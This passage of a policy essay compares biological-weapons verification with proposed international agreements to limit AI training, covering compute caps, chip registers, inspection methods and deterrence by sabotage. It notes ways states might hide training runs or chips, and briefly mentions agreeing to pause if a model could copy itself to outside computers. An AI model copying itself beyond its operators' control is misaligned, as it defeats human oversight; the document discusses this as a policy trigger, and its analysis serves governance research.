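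Meselson finally led a team to the city in 1992. The team worked out where the victims had been on the day of the leak, and found that most had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres downwind from the compound. Animals had died farther along the same line, in villages up to 50 kilometres away, and bad meat could not explain this pattern.

The map showed that Soviet officials had lied about the outbreak, but it did not by itself prove that they had broken the convention. Meselson's team estimated that the release could have been as small as a few milligrams, and a laboratory testing vaccines could legally hold more than that.

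The best evidence came from people inside the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described work on weapons at supposedly civilian sites. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher pressed Gorbachev about it privately. They were reluctant to accuse him in public because they wanted his help with other agreements.

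In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw chambers for testing explosives and more production equipment than vaccines seemed to require, which raised suspicions, but their hosts insisted that all the work was defensive.

President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and banned it that April. In May he said that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which happened when he was the Communist Party's leader in the region. Alibek left for the United States later that year and gave a much fuller account. Russia agreed in September to let British and American experts visit its civilian biological sites, but it never opened its main military ones.

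Secrecy had also prevented the United States from proving its own compliance. Alibek wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their abandoned facilities in December 1991. An unverified ban can therefore fail even if both governments would prefer to obey it, because neither can reassure the other.

### The protocol that failed

In 1991, before Yeltsin's admissions, the convention's members had set up a group of experts to assess ways to check compliance. In 1994 they set up a second group to draft a "legally binding instrument" (mandate quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). By spring 2001 the group's chairman had produced a text of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept some routine visits and allow investigations of suspected breaches.

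The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said it would not make cheating much easier to detect but would endanger American defence work and companies' trade secrets. Drug companies had lobbied hard against intrusive visits.

A hypothetical example supports the first objection. Suppose 10 of 10,000 laboratories work on weapons, and inspectors identify 90 per cent of these but also wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the others. They would catch nine cheats and accuse about 500 honest laboratories, so fewer than 2 per cent of their accusations would be correct. Supporters replied that the protocol did not have to identify every cheat. If inspectors might visit a declared site, a government would have to move its weapons work somewhere less convenient, where a defector or a satellite might expose it.

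The United States also kept some of its germ research secret. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that a CIA project had tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials called this defensive research, but the convention bans weapons designed to deliver germs, and lawyers disagreed about whether the project was legal. An inspector who found the same work in a Russian laboratory would probably have reported a violation.

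The convention still has no inspectors. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Governments are separately discussing compliance and verification ahead of a review conference in 2027. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), they made progress in August on a body to review new science, but had only five days of negotiation left to finish their report.

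### Two features of a technology

Vaynman and Volpe's theory generalises the problem that inspectors face in biology to other weapons, almost all of which have some civilian counterpart. In their theory, a government needs more intrusive inspections to detect cheating when the military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. Those inspections expose more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the armed forces and the economy use the technology widely.

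They tested this on 24 technologies. Five changed enough over time to count twice, which made 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several kinds of verification | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear material: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, biology since 1953: no agreement, or a ban without inspections |

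Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Satellites moved into it during the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but the Reagan administration said they would reveal too much about other American satellites.

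The theory explains these cases well, but it fits chemical weapons less well. They have the same scores as modern biology, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an extensive inspection system. Vaynman and Volpe explain that chemical companies were already heavily regulated and had fewer valuable secrets left, while biotechnology companies were making new discoveries and fought inspections. This is plausible, but it means the two scores could not have predicted which treaty would include inspections.

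They also score some results generously, finding strong support for the theory in 23 cases and evidence against it in none. They expect agreements with intrusive inspections to be possible for technologies that are hard to recognise but have few uses, yet they count both the failed missile freeze of 1964 and the Geneva Protocol, which had no inspections, as strong support. The theory is better at explaining what makes agreements difficult than at predicting whether governments will reach one.

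### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe put military AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to meet "insurmountable challenges". That conclusion is too sweeping for AI as a whole, because governments discuss three kinds of control, and each would require them to observe different things.

AI weapons fit the description best. A software update could let a drone that needs a human operator choose its own targets, and the aircraft would look the same afterwards. Armed forces will probably use similar software in many other systems, so an inspector who examined it could learn far more than whether a person had to approve an attack. The Lima promise on nuclear weapons concerns a much narrower use, but inspections would be no easier, because neither government would show the other how it orders a nuclear strike.

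AI training is a less clear case. The appendix to *Dual Use Deception* rates semiconductors and high-performance computers as widely used and their military and civilian uses as hard to distinguish, though it leaves them out of the main test because they are not weapons. A rule against training models for military purposes would have the same weakness as the ban on germs, since a model that finds software flaws can be used to defend a network or attack one. A cap on compute would avoid arguments about purpose, but inspectors would still have to tell one forbidden training run from many permitted ones on the same chips.

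Frontier training also requires far more money and equipment than most biology. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous germ, while only a few companies can assemble enough chips to train a frontier model. In this, training is closer to making nuclear material, which governments let inspectors monitor. But inspecting a uranium plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces, whereas inspecting a data centre may expose the secrets of many companies and agencies. Training is therefore near the edge of the dead zone, and would move further in if armed forces began to share data centres with commercial laboratories.

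Rules on access to models would be easier to check in one respect. Anyone can download published model weights, so a foreign government could detect a prohibited release without entering a building. It could not as easily detect whether a company had secretly given the weights to a friendly government or guarded them badly.

Vaynman and Volpe advise that, for technologies in the dead zone, agreements regulate what governments do with a technology instead of limiting who has it. A ban on publishing dangerous models would follow that advice. But Vaynman and Volpe concede that other countries can then respond only after the damage is done, which is a serious drawback once a company has published a model's weights.

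### A norm, or weapons that few governments wanted

Defenders of the convention say it did more than its record on cheating suggests. UNODA credits it with establishing a "strong norm" against biological weapons. The convention has 189 parties, including the United States and China, and no government now openly claims a right to have such weapons. The ban forced Soviet leaders to hide their programme, so they could not openly threaten anyone with it. It also gave Bush and Thatcher a legal basis for demanding that Gorbachev end the programme.

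The sceptical explanation is that most governments never wanted these weapons much. The American decision supports the sceptics, since Nixon gave up his programme before there was a convention to obey. The Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa wanted germ weapons more, and all three had programmes in the 1980s although they had signed the convention. (Iraq did not ratify it until 1991.)

A fall in the number of known biological weapons programmes after 1972 would be weak evidence of a norm against them, because many suspicions were probably false and some programmes may never have been discovered. An NTI report cites a study that found 44 countries had been suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915, but 18 of them probably never did.

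Better evidence would come from governments that had a military reason to want biological weapons but rejected them. Their archives might show generals asking for a programme and leaders refusing because of the convention. If the leaders instead cited cost or poor test results, that would suggest a lack of interest. Researchers could also look for scientists who refused to take part, or for governments that gave up trade or an alliance to punish a breach.

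New technology will provide another test of whether governments have held back from biological weapons because of a norm or because they had little interest in them. If genetic engineering makes germs easier to aim and control, their military value will rise. A norm should still restrain governments, but a lack of interest no longer would. Without inspections, outsiders might not find out for decades whether governments had held back.

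The norm against biological weapons is probably real but weak. It seems to have made cheating more embarrassing and made violators work harder to keep their programs secret. That may be enough to deter a government with only a mild interest in these weapons, but it did not stop governments that wanted them badly.

An unverified ban can still be worth signing if a country that complies would lose little if others cheated. American officials reasoned this way in the 1970s. A paper on chemical weapons in a State Department collection argued that the need for verification should depend on how useful a weapon was and how much a violation would endanger the United States. It also warned that accepting an unverifiable agreement might set a bad precedent for talks on missiles and nuclear tests.

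By that standard, a training cap is a poor candidate for an unverified promise. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons is a much better one, but the 1972 convention already forbids governments from making such weapons by any method, including AI. A new agreement would add more if it required developers to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and to withhold the weights of any model that could.

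## Draft treaties to limit AI training and how compliance could be checked

A cap on AI training would need inspectors, and several research groups have drafted agreements that provide for them. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders expect that superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. MIRI uses "superintelligence" in its usual sense, not the Trump administration's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt until researchers know how to build such systems safely, which could take decades.

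The drafters concede that neither government is worried enough to sign. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which closely resembles the MIRI text, also admits that its writers are "not well-versed in international law". But the draft is useful even to people who do not share MIRI's fears, because it sets out what inspectors would have to do to enforce a very low limit on AI training.

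### Two governments with a veto each

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could admit other members later. A technical body under the council would keep registers and organise inspections. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join, because they think a halt by the United States and China alone would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips from members. Taiwan makes most of these chips but could not sign as a state without angering Beijing, so the draft suggests copying the arrangement for nuclear power, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

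The rules depend on how many operations a training run uses. (10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.)

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers report the run in advance, show inspectors their code and data, and need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
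| Further training of models that already exist | Banned above 10²³ |

By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 used about 500 times as much training compute as the ban would allow. DeepSeek-V3, a much cheaper Chinese model, used three times as much as the ban would allow. Companies could keep running such models but could not train new ones with that much compute.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored building. Each country would have 120 days to register the location, type and serial numbers of these chips, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips but would have to give two weeks' notice before moving them.

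A government that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council approved it by consensus, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Read literally, the consensus rule would let China veto an inspection in China and block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this article, avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. An AI agreement could let inspections go ahead unless both governments objected.

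### How many chips a forbidden run needs

A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed, would do about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or roughly 29,000 chips for 100 days. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 290 chips for the same time.

Proposals for a legal limit on compute go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), and the limits they propose vary widely. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals, four of which specify a limit. MIRI's limit is the lowest of the four. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁵ operations, while Miotti and colleagues and the physicist Anthony Aguirre would each allow up to 10²⁷.

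| Size of run | Chips needed for 100 days | Approximate power | Who would ban larger runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 megawatts | MIRI |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 megawatts | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 megawatts | None of the four |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 megawatts | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre |

A country could also cheat by training on fewer chips for longer. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s. A data centre just below that size could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, more than 100 times MIRI's limit. With 1,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take almost eight years. Satellites could therefore help to enforce a limit of around 10²⁶ operations, but a much lower limit would require governments to find clusters too small for satellites to identify reliably.

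MIRI's 16-chip rule is meant to close this gap. By the same calculation, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume that the chips use faster, less precise arithmetic. Either way, few people would attempt a run that long. A typical server holds eight H100s, so the main difficulty would become finding every cluster larger than two servers, rather than detecting training runs.

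### Finding data centres

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually gets rid of the heat through cooling towers, which look out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100 chips, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. One researcher wrote a program to spot data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found all those above 10 megawatts in its test and missed the four smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies have better images, so data centres below 10 megawatts may also be detectable.

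Electricity records have a similar weakness. AI chips draw power steadily day and night, which distinguishes them from most offices but not from cryptocurrency mines or aluminium smelters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. Inspectors could visit all of the first group but not all of the second. They would also need power companies to share their records, which a cheating government could prevent.

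Sales records may be the best way to find existing chips. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They think nobody could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips that a government had hidden. A site with 100,000 chips could do 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, which is not far below what was needed to train Grok 4. Satellites alone therefore couldn't verify even a high limit on training compute.

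New chips are easier to track because their production depends on TSMC, ASML and three makers of specialised memory. Inspectors at the chip factories could record each chip before it left.

They could then check the chip's location from a distance. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls this a new but non-invasive way to enforce American export controls, and suggests that such controls could be a testing ground for later AI agreements. If Congress passed the Cotton bill's tracking requirement, the United States would be building part of a treaty's verification system to enforce its own export controls. However,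 a location check only detects a violation, and somebody still has to act on it.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are computing without learning the owner's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, led the overview, which draws on published work and 18 interviews with experts.

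| Layer | What it does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Log what each chip has run | Simple versions exist, but both sides must trust the chip's maker, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Copy the data that pass between chips, to compare with the work the owner declared | Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips, but the analysis is an unsolved problem |
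| Physical sensors | Measure power use and other signals, to check that the declared work adds up | They fit existing chips, but need tamper-proof enclosures and a separate trusted computer |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Governments could start now, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Let inspectors question staff | Governments could start now, but staff may lie |
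| Intelligence | Uses spies and intercepted messages | Governments already do this, but others cannot easily check the results |

Inspectors use physical sensors together with records that let them repeat part of a computation. During training, a laboratory saves copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with its code and data. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, rerun them on computers that both sides trust, and check whether they get the same weights. If a laboratory had falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, checking 60 of them would expose it about 95 per cent of the time. The weights can differ slightly even when the laboratory is honest, because chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so inspectors need to know how much difference to allow.

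Rerunning a computation shows that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors must also compare the declared work with the total the chips could have done. Over 100 days, 10,000 chips can do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the inspectors' measurements were off by 5 per cent, they could miss 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than enough for a training run that MIRI's draft would forbid. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the same error would hardly matter.

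Low limits are therefore harder to police inside known data centres as well as outside them. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic because inspectors monitor each chip individually, but that helps only if the measurements are very accurate. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for rules about thousands of chips working for months, and MIRI's limit is mostly below that scale.

Scher and colleagues propose some cruder checks in the meantime. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does, at least with the methods of 2025. Inspectors could therefore make a data centre use slow connections between its chips, so that it could run models for customers but not train large ones. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Verifying that a chip is off is much easier than working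 out what it is computing, but nobody could use the chips while they were off.

These cruder checks are the only technical ones governments could rely on soon. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure features inside chips would take two to five years to develop, and saw no significant progress in the following year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that treaty proposals still depend on technology that does "not yet exist at governance grade". Getting both sides to trust such chips may take longer than engineering them. Beijing already worried that Washington might tamper with the H200 chips it was selling, and it would have more reason to worry about an American chip designed to report on its user. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding this problem by recording a cluster's data traffic without a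 processor that both sides have to trust.

The proposals overlap a great deal. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report whose lead author was Ben Harack of Oxford University. The report combines chip registers, inspections, satellites, power data and whistleblowers with cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones, which the two consider the most likely point of failure.

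None of these methods shows whether a model is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear arms control, where inspectors make physical measurements that other experts can repeat; AI has no equivalent for detecting harm in advance. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, think governments can still constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Both can be right, because an auditor can confirm how much compute a company used, or that it ran a test, without knowing whether the model is safe. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say they use compute as a stand-in because the science of AI safety is too immature for a better rule.

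### Researchers who might talk

Whistleblowers matter most for undeclared sites, where inspectors have no devices to read. MIRI's draft would forbid retaliation against them, cancel any contract that required their silence, and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers and that perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. If many of them disappeared into a secret project, a foreign intelligence agency would probably notice. However, a training run on 290 chips might need only a handful of researchers.

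The Soviet germ-weapons programme was far larger than that, yet no senior insider exposed it until 16 years after Biopreparat was created. Beijing would not readily accept the offer of asylum either. An American promise to resettle Chinese AI researchers who reported violations would look like an attempt to recruit China's best scientists, and some people would probably invent violations to get a visa. The draft also lets American officials interview Chinese researchers, with Chinese officials present if Beijing wishes. Few researchers would confess in those conditions, though inspectors might learn something from contradictions between their accounts.

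### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 chips to train today would take about 120 in five years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved as much compute as about two years of ordinary progress. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the thresholds of the 2025 draft, although researchers have improved their methods since then.

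MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training over scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban completely and which to allow under supervision. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing diseases, would remain unrestricted. Each country would have to punish violations, and inspectors could interview researchers, follow their careers and place auditors in some organisations.

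The draft's limits on research are the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher can write an idea on one page and test it on a small computer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores methods for checking such limits but acknowledges that research on verification could also help evaders. In the United States, a ban on publishing or teaching the restricted research would face a constitutional challenge. The closest precedent is a 1946 law that makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government used the law to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

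AI models may also do the research themselves. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in 2025, they thought finished models could not yet advance AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Leading laboratories have since given AI agents a growing share of their research. Inspectors would now also have to check what finished models were working on, which Scher and colleagues considered much harder and more invasive. They give this as a reason to stop early, but it also means their own draft would no longer be sufficient.

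*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a pause could last between a leading country and a follower. The countries cooperate as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. As compute grows during the pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. Safety research that both countries match and verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months.

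The exact numbers depend on Gan's assumptions, but they are a good reason to question a plan for a halt of several decades. Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council could gain time by limiting how many AI chips the world makes each year.

### Smuggled and home-made chips

A chip register would be inaccurate if the first count missed chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by a Georgetown University research centre, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips were as fast as the one in the example above, they could complete 15 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each in 100 days.

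Supporters of a treaty can reply that it would oblige China to declare these chips, whereas export controls give the owners a strong reason to hide them. But a Chinese company that registered smuggled chips would be giving the US government evidence of the smuggling, including serial numbers. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for past smuggling, which MIRI's draft does not include and which members of Congress who want tighter controls would strongly oppose.

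China could also make chips that no foreign company had recorded. Koopmanschap and Barten think that no country can yet run a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such factories are too large and complex to hide. The draft would stop production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor, so Beijing would have to let foreign inspectors into its known plants, which it built to escape American pressure, or close them. It might agree if Chinese inspectors got the same access to TSMC's factory in Arizona as American inspectors got to the Chinese plants.

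### Secrets and the American lead

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a company that wanted to train an AI system on 16 chips for about 18 days would reach the threshold for showing its code and data to American and Chinese inspectors. Either government could refuse permission, which would let it delay products from the other country's companies. Inspectors would have to read the material on site and could not take copies, but they could still remember useful ideas.

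Scher and colleagues would allow lighter and more automated checks at military and intelligence sites. This would protect secrets but leave more doubt about compliance in the places where a government would be most likely to cheat. A stronger reply to concerns about secrecy is that commercial secrets would be worth less during a halt. If companies could use only training methods on an approved list, a rival would gain little by learning one, although secrets about weapons and surveillance would keep their value.

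Scher and colleagues admit that the draft treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead" in future development, and the United States would give up the chance to get further ahead. But American companies could keep running their existing models on most of the world's chips, while the limit on further training would stop Chinese companies from greatly improving their own models and catching up.

Gan's model suggests that the American advantage would last longer than it appears. A follower advances partly by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American development would also slow Chinese development, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. This is an argument for the United States to slow down without waiting for China to agree.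 The same group's earlier proposal for an international slowdown, *AI 2040: Plan A*, put the international agreement first.

Terms that reassure Washington could put Beijing off. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) predicts that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten to severely restrict trade until China agrees to a mutual slowdown. But China could respond by cutting off rare earths again, and tariffs have so far been better at getting it to sign agreements than to comply with them. The joint laboratory Salib earlier proposed with Goldstein would do more to address China's objection to being kept in second place. The United States could also give China access to the best existing American models during a halt, with safeguards against misuse. Scher and colleagues suggest offering other countries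 access to AI infrastructure as an inducement, and Beijing could ask for the same.

### Force, with or without a treaty

MIRI's draft ultimately relies on force. If a member had credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence, it could sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The member would normally have to try sanctions and the UN Security Council first, and would have to announce what it was attacking and when it would stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips, and other members could still attack it afterwards.

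The drafters' precedents for such attacks are strikes on Iraq and Iran, which could not retaliate on anything like the scale that China or the United States could. No American president would treat a Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas as treaty enforcement.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of attack could restrain both countries without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's work on AI. They reason that if a state's rival is about to build a vastly more capable AI, the state is in danger whether or not the rival can control it. They therefore expect the state to disable the project before it succeeds, and they think a rival that foresees this will not try. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the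 nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Deterrence has the great advantage that neither government has to sign anything or let inspectors in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats it as a promising alternative to a race but identifies serious limits. Threatening to attack AI projects risks a war, and would probably slow AI development without stopping it permanently. If companies learned to protect their projects against hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

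Nuclear deterrence also depends less on a government's judgement. A country with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can still retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, it has to attack first, based on an estimate of what a foreign laboratory is about to achieve. That estimate could be too high or too low, since laboratories do not announce their best unreleased models. Bombing a building also does not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

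Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's account of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) plausibly describes how governments might behave if they believed superintelligence was close. As a way to prevent superintelligence, though, MAIM has most of the verification problems of a treaty and does not provide for inspectors. An agreement to exchange information about large data centres would make deterrence safer even if it set no limits, because each government would be less likely to attack over a false alarm.

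### Narrower agreements

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt their whole draft at once. They outline a possible path that begins with a joint promise by the United States and China not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. The two countries would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. They would test verification methods before accepting any ban.

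A rule on testing could come before a limit on training. Baker and colleagues give the example of requiring companies to test whether a frontier model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to deal with any serious risk before releasing the model widely. Inspectors would have to confirm that the company had tested the same model it was selling. The company could give them a digital fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the model's weights and changes if they are altered, but doesn't reveal them. Showing that the tests were thorough would be harder, because a company that disliked the rule could make little effort to bring out the model's dangerous abilities.

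An agreement to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists would be easier to check where companies publish their weights. MIRI lists common standards for open-weight models among the steps Washington and Beijing could take now. But MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep policy on open models out of the talks because of Beijing's suspicions. This makes a rule on open models one of the most awkward to propose, even though it is the easiest narrow rule to verify. It would look fairer if it applied equally to closed models and required American companies to protect their weights against theft.

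Other proposals fall between a technical exchange and a ban on training. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, favours shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which she thinks could work without trust. For instance, the two governments might agree in advance to pause if a model could copy itself to outside computers. They would still need to verify that each side reported the warning sign, since the laboratory that saw it first would have a strong reason to keep quiet. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, did not expect a treaty from the September 2026 talks but wanted the two sides to discuss loss of control and how to moderate the speed of development.

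In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, quoted by Lifland and colleagues, asking Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask for a limit, so a government could agree to their request while undecided about a treaty.

Chinese and American experts can also research verification together. In November 2026 a group that included scholars from both countries published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on the possibilities and limits of such cooperation. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and hiring people to try to defeat the proposed methods. Each government could offer one civilian data centre that holds no secrets, and let the other's engineers test whether their meters and reruns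 could detect a training run that the hosts had tried to hide.
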